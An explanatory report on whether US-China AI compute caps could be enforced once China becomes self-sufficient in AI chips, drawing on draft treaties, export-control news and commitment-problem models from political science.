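# Enforcing AI compute limits after a rival can make its own chips

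## What compute limits are and what control of chips does for them

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power, or compute, that a state or the companies under its laws may use to train or run AI systems. The ceiling can apply to the size of a single training run or to the stock of AI chips that a state operates, and both kinds are called compute caps. The main proposals center on the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place.

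Such a cap looks enforceable because the United States and its partners control most of the supply of advanced AI chips. That control gives Washington chip leverage, the bargaining power that comes from being able to grant or deny another state AI chips or the means to make them. China is working to end its dependence. Once it reaches self-sufficiency, meaning that it can make enough chips at home for a stated purpose, the threat of a cutoff can no longer hold it to an agreement. Both governments can foresee this, so any promise China makes beforehand is open to doubt from the start. Beijing, in turn, worries that a supplier able to cut it off for breaking an agreement could also do so for any other reason.

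### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. AI chips are commonly compared with the H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit.

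A training run is the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds to an input. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single steps of arithmetic. The total follows from four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × rated operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

At full rated speed, sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. Ten thousand H100s need a little over a day to perform 10^24. At half the rated speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, all these times double. Rules about training therefore turn into rules about chips, because a small enough number of chips cannot reach a forbidden total in any useful time. Inspectors can also count chips, whereas they cannot observe FLOP from outside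 a building.

A FLOP threshold is a number of operations above which a training run needs permission or is illegal. Governments use it as a proxy for the finished model's abilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year, so after two years a run at an unchanged cap would produce a model that once took nine times the compute. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

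### Who decides who gets chips

Very few companies can design a competitive AI chip, and fewer still can manufacture one. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposal he helped write, names Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. The factories depend on specialized machines for printing, etching, testing and packaging chips, so governments can also intervene in the supply of those machines.

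The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and sales of advanced AI chips since 2022. Its rules also apply to factories abroad. When a chip designer without US approval sends an advanced design to a manufacturer, US export law treats the chip as restricted unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives manufacturers and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

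Alexander calls control of the chip supply easy because all the relevant firms are in the United States, in China or in states that depend on one of them. But Huawei and SMIC answer to Beijing, and the United States cannot tell them whom to supply. It can slow them by withholding chipmaking machines, but each advance they make puts a larger share of the world's chips outside US control.

### Three jobs that control of chips does

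Access to chips is a reward for joining an agreement. Under the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure as one inducement to sign. The less a state needs the chips, the weaker this inducement is. The best Nvidia chip that China may currently buy, under license, is the H200, a second-tier model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that few Chinese orders had come in while China tries to build its own industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government whose industry is behind may still turn down better foreign chips to give its own chipmakers customers. If China is doing this, the reward has begun to lose value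 well before China matches the technology.

A chip cutoff would punish a state for leaving the agreement, but slowly, because it stops new deliveries and leaves installed chips running. A state that had stockpiled chips, or had already trained the model it wanted, would feel little effect at first. The cutoff also depends on every major supplier joining in.

Controlling the supply chain also lets the parties learn how many chips exist and roughly where they went. There are so few factories that an auditor at each one could record nearly every new chip, and sales records can help trace older ones. The US government already uses export law to gather this kind of information. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify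 their end users. The events that led to the rule suggest that records of where chips are and who uses them have been incomplete. Chinese companies could rent time on American chips in Southeast Asia because controls on physical exports did not cover rentals, and Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based supplier of computing power, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

One of these jobs can fail while the others still get done. A state with its own factories can ignore both the reward and the threat, even if inspectors inside those factories keep an accurate count. Smuggling can make the count inaccurate while the smuggler's country still imports nearly all its chips and so still responds to the reward and the threat. An agreement that has to outlast chip leverage therefore needs a separate replacement for each job, because a good substitute for one may do nothing for another.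 Inspections, for example, can reveal that a party is cheating without giving it any reason to stop.

| Job | Holds as long as | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | the other state wants chips that it cannot make | a share in AI services, income or technology that it would value even with its own chips |
| Punishment for leaving | some flow of chips or equipment remains to be stopped | caps that the other side can lift in reply; other trade dependencies; sabotage or force |
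| Count of chips | the parties can see the output of every large factory | inspectors and monitoring devices in factories and data centers |

### The MIRI draft treaty

Two proposals are far more detailed than the rest. One is a draft that MIRI published in November 2025. Its purpose is to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

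The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom may refuse. Smaller runs need no permission. Companies had already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms, and the draft also restricts research into such improvements.

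To make the thresholds checkable, the draft requires each party to move any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than sixteen H100s into a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Each party must then file a register of these chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and may not destroy chips, even broken ones, without supervision. The search covers old chips as well as new production because, the drafters argue, the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share of the world's stock.

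An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the arrangement. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a FLOP threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The cap has to fall as algorithms improve, so either government can block a lasting reduction by withholding its consent.

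Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist and that it would give up the American lead in AI. They counter with an estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also offer a staged version of the treaty that begins with transparency measures.

### Plan A

The other detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

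Under the scenario's central deal, both countries jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into licensed data centers ("whitesites") that the other side's auditors may inspect. The group expects the search to find all but 1.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander reports that the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready. The MIRI draft freezes training at a fixed level, while Plan A sets a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Other states follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these produce.

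The proposals also differ on research. The MIRI draft restricts it, while Plan A has total research transparency as one of its four principles, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. If everyone knows the same methods, who is ahead depends more on how many chips each side has, and counting those chips accurately becomes more important.

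In the scenario, China would agree to a deal because it shares the fear of losing control of AI and is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing because they would erode the American lead, and Washington would probably refuse them for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Both governments might therefore refuse to sign even if the inspection scheme would work exactly as designed.

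Both proposals put Chinese chips and factories under the same supervision as American ones, and the MIRI draft aims its export controls mainly at states outside the agreement. Between the two leading powers, chip control is therefore mainly a way to count chips. This makes both schemes less vulnerable to Chinese self-sufficiency than a simple deal trading chips for restraint would be. It does not settle what would happen if China left the agreement and withdrew its factories from supervision.

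### What exists at the end of 2026

No binding agreement limits the compute of the United States or China. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls that pledge the most significant result of a modest process.

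Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September, within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" in its report, *China,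 U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The agenda for US-China talks on AI is narrow. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent described a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent said the two presidents agreed at Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. Euronews summed up their differences that day in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

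On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, but it does not include a compute cap.

The United States uses its control of chips to deny them to China, without asking China to limit its compute in exchange for access. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it issued the rule on rented computing power in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. An agreement based on chip leverage depends on continued sales, because a cutoff can only threaten a country that is still receiving chips. The best chips are already barred and there are few orders for the H200, so the United States would probably have to sell more before it could credibly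 threaten to stop, and China would have to want what it was selling.

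## Testing whether a promise made under dependence can be believed

The doubt about a Chinese promise to limit compute reflects what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because both know that one of them will later have reason to break it. Political scientists developed the argument to explain wars between rising and declining states. With some changes, it also applies to chips, and anyone judging a draft agreement can use it to identify a few quantities to estimate.

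### Fearon's argument about war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains why rational governments can end up fighting even though war is costly and some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than war would. They may conceal or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. Or they may understand each other perfectly but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

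To study the problem of trust by itself, Fearon assumes that neither side hides anything. In every period, a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, divide something worth 1. A proposes a division, and B accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides every later division. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and rises to p2 from the second period on.

The result comes from reasoning backward. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over. Nothing A promised earlier changes this, because no court or police force can hold A to its word. The most A can do for B is to hand over everything in the present period, while A is still weak. B then has to compare one very good period, followed by many poor ones, with its prospects if it fights today at better odds. It attacks if

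δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to this one.

In this account, B fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not a later attack by A. Assurances of goodwill do not help, because B does not doubt A's motives. A sincere Chinese government and a well-informed American one could therefore still fail to agree on compute limits.

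Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not go so far as to blame the war on this problem. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk that it would not.

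### Powell's condition

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) extends the argument beyond war to coups, economic sanctions and any other inefficient way of imposing an outcome. One of its cases, taken from the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, concerns a party that rarely wins elections but is now in office. Both parties might do better if each left the other's policies alone. But the weak party expects its opponents to return soon and overturn its work, so it surrounds its policy with procedures that are hard to change, which make the policy work less well but help it survive. To lock in an outcome is to use present strength, at some loss, to secure something that will last after that strength is gone. A government that tightens chip controls while its rival still needs its chips is in much the same position as the weak party.

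Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out when the danger arises. Two parties share a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future shares. Either can lock in a share by using power, which wastes some of the benefits, and the amounts they can lock in change over time. To buy off its temporarily stronger opponent, the rising party must offer at least what the opponent could lock in. Its offer has an upper limit:

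largest credible offer = all of this period's benefits + δ × (all later benefits − what the rising party will be able to secure for itself)

The rising party cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could secure alone, so it cannot offer that amount to the declining party. If the declining party can secure more than the largest credible offer, every efficient bargain fails.

Powell also writes that bargaining breaks down when the amount one party can secure rises, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the benefit left over after each party has received what it could secure alone. For wars between very patient states, no deal holds when Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys and Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, no deal holds when that chance jumps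 by more than 25 percentage points.

Real shifts in power between great powers may rarely be that abrupt. Powell suggests that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to explain wars this way, although he admits that it is very hard to find realistic values for such a simple model. He considers the evidence strongest in domestic politics, where de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives with a weak hold on a state legislature were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which would restrain spending after they lost power. But leverage from chips could disappear faster than ordinary military advantage if a few Chinese factories solved their main technical problems at about the same time.

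### A worked example with chips

Instead of going to war, a chip holder can tighten controls on chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power. It can also use its present lead in compute to race toward more capable AI. Each option would lead to lost sales, retaliation in other areas of trade, or less care over safety.

Suppose the two states divide a value of 1 in each of two periods, without discounting. If the chip holder acts now, it secures 0.7 in each period but gives up 0.2 once to do so, for a total of 1.2. The rising state gets the other 0.3 in each period, for a total of 0.6.

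Suppose the rising state, once it can make enough chips for its own frontier training, will leave the chip holder 0.4. A deal must then give the chip holder at least 0.8 in the first period. If it gives exactly 0.8, the rising state gets 0.2 now and 0.6 later, and that total of 0.8 is more than the 0.6 it would get if the chip holder acted. Any first-period share for the chip holder from 0.8 to 1 leaves both states at least as well off as without a deal.

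Now suppose the rising state will later leave the chip holder only 0.1. The chip holder would then need 1.1 in the first period, but there is only 1 to give, so no deal works. Both states would prefer a split of 0.65 to 0.35 in each period, which would give the chip holder 1.3 and the rising state 0.7, rather than 1.2 and 0.6. That split fails because the rising state has no reason to hand over 0.65 in the second period if it can hand over only 0.1.

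Powell's comparison gives the same answer. The rising state can count on 0.6 over both periods today, and on 0.9 in the second period alone after the shift. That rise of 0.3 is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the 0.2 that would have been lost by acting.

The result changes with the assumptions about acting as well as with those about the shift:

| Assumptions | Chip holder's total from acting now | Left to it later | Needed in the first period | Can a deal work? |
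|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate shift | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | yes |
| Large shift | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | no |
| Large shift, acting costs 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |
| Large shift, acting locks in only 0.6 per period | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |

The last row matters a great deal for chips. Two American officials could agree completely about China's intentions and still disagree about whether a deal is worth signing, if one thinks export controls can hold China back for a decade and the other thinks they mainly bring Huawei more customers. The more effective the controls, the more the rising state has to offer up front. Washington's existing controls are already part of this action, so by signing it would give up whatever further advantage it expects from keeping or tightening them.

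### The chip holder's promise is doubtful too

Beijing has reason to fear a cutoff unrelated to any compute agreement, since Washington imposed its controls when there was no such agreement to break. A state that expects its supplier to exploit its dependence later has good reason to secure a supply of its own by building a chip industry, even if the chips are worse and the same money would buy more abroad.

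In the version of the worked example where the deal holds, the rising state accepts 0.2 in the first period because it expects 0.6 in the second. Suppose the chip holder also asks it to stop building factories. The rising state then stays dependent, and the chip holder can push it back to 0.3 in the second period. Its total would be 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would have had with no deal. Beijing's reason to concede early is therefore the same later strength that worries Washington. A draft that removes that strength has to offer Beijing something else in return that Washington cannot withdraw.

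Fearon describes a similar refusal. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. Beijing could likewise see a limit on Chinese chip factories as a modest demand that would make the next one harder to refuse.

Each doubt strengthens the other, even if neither government is hostile. China's factories reduce the leverage Washington can expect to have later, which strengthens the case for tightening controls now. Tighter controls then make American supply look less reliable, which gives China more reason to build factories.

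The United States also lacks a credible promise to punish a later breach. Fearon points out that a declining state would not lose bargaining power, and would have no reason to attack early, if it could bind itself to fight later whatever the consequences. Similarly, Washington could wait if it could guarantee a severe response to a breach ten years from now. But that response is hard to guarantee in advance because it will be expensive and may achieve little.

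China may also think of itself as the declining side. If American companies are close to a decisive advance in AI, American power is about to increase sharply, and Beijing has to consider what Washington would leave it afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument in this way and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A drafter therefore has to run the test twice, once for the loss of chip leverage and once for an American breakthrough.

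### Bargaining over the sources of power

If a rising state can't be trusted because of its future strength, it could offer to give up some of that strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two states that bargain over both territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. War never occurs in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state can hand over enough of its future power to make its promise believable. In the worked example, this would mean limiting the rising state's chip factories so that it can't push the chip holder below 0.4. The limit would turn the second case into the first, provided that the rising state gets something for accepting it.

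Chadefaux's best historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had the fastest-growing navy and an economy that would soon have let it overtake Britain, but it called the conference anyway, and the treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux adds that such bargains are probably more common than they seem, since states often hold back quietly to avoid alarming others. That is plausible but hard to check, because preventive wars would also be rare if power seldom shifted fast enough to cause one.

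Chadefaux lists several conditions under which the remedy fails, and some fit AI chips closely. A state cannot hand over knowledge or experience, and much of what China gains by making chips is the skill of its engineers. He replies that intangible strengths count mainly in combination with material ones. That is fair for chips, since engineers cannot make them without machines, but a skilled workforce could rebuild a dismantled industry much faster than it built the original.

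A harder problem is that the same resource may provide both wealth and power. Chadefaux remarks that China might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbors. AI chips run commercial services as well as weapons research, so a cap tight enough to reassure Washington could make Beijing give up more than it gains from the agreement.

Bargaining can also fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining state does, because a rising state accepts a poor deal today in the expectation of a better one later. Chadefaux guesses that autocracies are more patient than democracies, which would make a rising China easier to bargain with than a rising democracy, but he warns that nobody can observe patience directly. With AI, patience probably depends less on the type of government than on beliefs about timing. Leaders who expect the lead in AI to be settled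 within three years will not give up those years for a better position in the 2030s.

Fearon (1996) reached a related result earlier in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In his model, land won today improves a state's odds in a war tomorrow. The stronger state takes land in a series of slices, each just small enough that its rival prefers losing it to fighting, so the two avoid war even though one concession leads to another. The side that starts out weaker loses nearly everything over time if a little extra land greatly improves the odds of winning. Otherwise, the two settle at a stable division.

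Fearon's model again leads to war if a small transfer can cause a sudden jump in power, such as when a state gains control of a mountain pass. A jump of any size can be enough if the states are patient. Powell attributes this to how Fearon measures the losses from war, which become negligible when states care a great deal about the future. If war instead destroys a fixed share of all benefits, only a fairly large jump guarantees fighting. When that share is a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

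Because chips are easy to divide, two governments can adjust a cap by a few thousand at a time, with each side making a small concession in response to the other's. Sudden jumps in capability are more likely to come from what the chips depend on or make possible. A country that has learned to build the machines that print advanced circuits can build many of them, and one training run might produce a model that speeds up all later AI research. Gradual concessions work best for the stock of ordinary chips, while the two sides need to agree on terms for these jumps before they happen.

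Some people would object that rivals have nothing to bargain over because superintelligence cannot be shared. Powell argues that, in general, two states could always raffle an indivisible prize, giving each the same chance of winning as a war would, without the damage of fighting. They don't because the loser would not accept the result. An indivisible prize is therefore another commitment problem, with the same remedies, if there are any.

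### Slow shifts and hidden ones

Powell emphasizes large, rapid shifts in power, but the political scientist Colin Krainin argues that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist. A short calculation supports him, so gradual progress in Chinese chipmaking would not necessarily remove the danger.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year indefinitely, and each year counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A showdown at any time would destroy a fifth of what remains. The chip holder would now win 70 percent of the rest, or 5.6, but its share will eventually fall to 10 percent. If it falls 15 points a year for four years, the best the rising state can credibly offer is everything for those four years and then the little it would still be willing to give. That comes to about 5.3, less than the chip holder could win now, so no deal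 works. If the decline takes five years, the offer rises to about 5.7, and this test no longer rules out a deal. A one-time drop would have to exceed 31 points to rule one out, about twice the yearly decline in the four-year case, so a drafter who looks only at next year's change in Chinese output would miss the problem.

In such a model, caring more about the future makes matters worse for the declining side, because more of what it values falls in the period when it is weak. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested this in laboratory experiments based on Fearon's model. Participants bargained over a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and a higher chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes. In many experiments on cooperation, by contrast, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Tingley's results are good evidence that people can see the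 problem and respond to it when real money is at stake. They don't provide an estimate of how often governments would do so, because governments have advisers, years to deliberate and many other dealings with each other.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro place more weight on uncertainty. In their account, a state chooses whether to build up its power. If its rival could see the build-up in time, the threat of attack would deter the state, so power would not shift and there would be no war. The danger comes from programs the rival cannot observe well, because it may miss a real one or attack over one that does not exist.

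Suppose the chip holder in the worked example does not know whether the rising state will later leave it 0.4 or 0.1. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects 0.25 and asks for 0.95 in the first period, when 0.8 would have been enough had it been sure of getting 0.4. If it puts the chance of getting only 0.1 above two in three, no first-period offer is large enough. A rising state with no secret factories can therefore lose a deal because it cannot prove that it has none. Inspection then helps the inspected state too, since proving this lets it offer less in the first period.

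### Where chips differ from war

In these models a war settles the dispute permanently, whereas a state under chip controls keeps building factories, hiring engineers and looking for other suppliers. Racing ahead also brings little lasting gain unless the lead itself lasts. The chip holder's 0.7 per period is therefore probably too high over a long horizon, which makes a deal easier to reach than the war models imply. The exception would be an AI system powerful enough to keep its owner permanently ahead. If leaders believe such a system is close, the war models fit much better.

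Most breaches of a compute agreement would not be final, so the threat of retaliation can help enforce it. Fearon compares states that would gain a large advantage from striking first to two gunslingers, each of whom would shoot the other in the back if he could. Threats of retaliation are useless in that case because the victim would be dead. A state that discovers an illegal data center can still respond, provided it finds out before the violation has given the other side a decisive lead. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) treats agreements as a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does. When both sides expect an agreement to last, enforcement is easier because they have more to lose by cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms at the start, since they will live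 with those terms for a long time. Bargaining over a permanent compute agreement is therefore likely to be harder than bargaining over a two-year one.

The war models also assume that the two sides are dividing a fixed amount. If an unrestrained race could lead to a disaster that harms both countries, acting now risks more than lost sales, and the third row of the table shows how a larger loss can preserve a deal that would otherwise fail. The larger loss helps only to the extent that the government deciding whether to race believes the disaster could happen.

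Neither state is a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if victory improves its chance of staying in office. A president who gains votes by being tough on China, or a Chinese ministry whose budget depends on the domestic chip program, could turn down a deal that passes every test above. Powell also describes states that choose war because deterring an enemy year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The nearest equivalent for compute is the running cost of inspections and export enforcement, so an agreement that costs little to enforce gives both sides less reason to look for a way to end the rivalry altogether.

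Powell shows that the condition never holds in a setting that stays the same from one period to the next. In such a setting, patient parties can sustain an efficient agreement by threatening to stop cooperating. Two states may come close to this if both make enough chips for frontier training and each can respond to the other's violations. If so, the most dangerous time for a compute agreement is the transition, when one side can see that it is losing leverage but still has enough to be tempted to use it.

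## Estimating when control of chips stops working

China can probably already make enough chips for one training run large enough that an agreement would forbid it. Its factories cannot yet meet Chinese companies' demand, and they are unlikely to match American output before 2030. A date for Chinese self-sufficiency therefore means little unless it specifies which of these three levels of production it refers to.

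American leverage weakens in stages. Once China can carry out a forbidden run on its own chips, the United States can no longer prevent a violation by withholding chips. It can still threaten to punish one by cutting off the foreign chips that Chinese companies need for everyday business, but that threat weakens as China's chip production approaches its own demand. The last stage is parity, when China's computing power equals that of the leading state. Until then, Beijing would expect to be behind in any race that followed the end of an agreement, which gives it another reason to stay in.

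### Enough chips for one forbidden run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A developer has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 29 days. Other caps change the times in proportion:

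| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A cap as low as the MIRI draft's would be within reach of a thousand chips in a month.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Huawei's newest AI chip for memory-heavy work, the Ascend 950DT, reaches that speed on 8-bit numbers, according to the research group Epoch AI. Chips process 8-bit numbers faster, but the numbers are less precise. If 16-bit arithmetic halves the Ascend's speed, as it does the H100's, a developer who needs the extra precision would need twice as many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026, so even 20,000 would be about 6 percent of that year's production. A government could set that many aside for a secret project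 while its companies were still short of chips.

It could also use chips it already has. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, written testimony to a US Senate committee, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded before the end of 2025 that China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 processors. In terms of chip numbers, the first threshold has therefore already been passed, and cutting off new deliveries would not change that.

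Software is a more serious obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Bresnick (2026) points out in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the Chinese startup Zhipu AI has since released a model trained on domestic chips. One success does not establish that Chinese developers can routinely get 40 percent of the rated speed from a very large cluster. Even at 20 percent, though, 100,000 chips would finish training in two months.

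The number of operations needed to train a dangerous model is also falling. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to define frontier models, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25.

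The disclosure set off an argument about compute agreements within a day. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) called it bad news for proposals that rely on verifying compute, particularly Plan A. Plan A would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, a secret project becomes easier and a pause cannot last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would need 87 days for that. Nesov's reply matters for where to set a cap, but it hardly changes whether China has enough chips to exceed one.

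Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model of the same ability. At that rate, a 289-day run would take 96 days after one year and 32 after two. If the cap were lowered to keep pace, a state would need fewer chips each year to break it.

The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a frontier model, which favors the chip holder. Developers also use large amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A state needs far more than 10,000 chips if it has to discover the methods itself, but it may need little more than the compute for the final run if it can read about the methods, steal them, or imitate a rival's model by training on its answers.

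### Enough for ordinary demand at home

Chinese suppliers have already taken most of their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported a forecast from TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei:

| Source of AI chips in servers sold in China | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% | 23% |
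| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

The brokerage Bernstein expects Huawei to hold about half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 percent, after each held roughly 40 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the company's Chinese share at zero, Tom's Hardware reported. These estimates don't count the same things, but both show Nvidia's share falling.

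Market share counts only the chips that customers managed to buy. Beijing has told data center operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and as of June it had not approved imports of the H200. Both policies raise the domestic share without increasing the supply of chips. Rui Ma, who follows Chinese technology companies, said in June that demand in China still exceeded supply.

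China lacks the chips that matter most to a compute agreement, those used to train frontier models. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these from China's overall chip share. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in other countries' data centers, and figures for sales inside China probably leave out that computing power. A Chinese company might therefore run its chatbot entirely on Huawei chips and still depend on Nvidia to train the next version.

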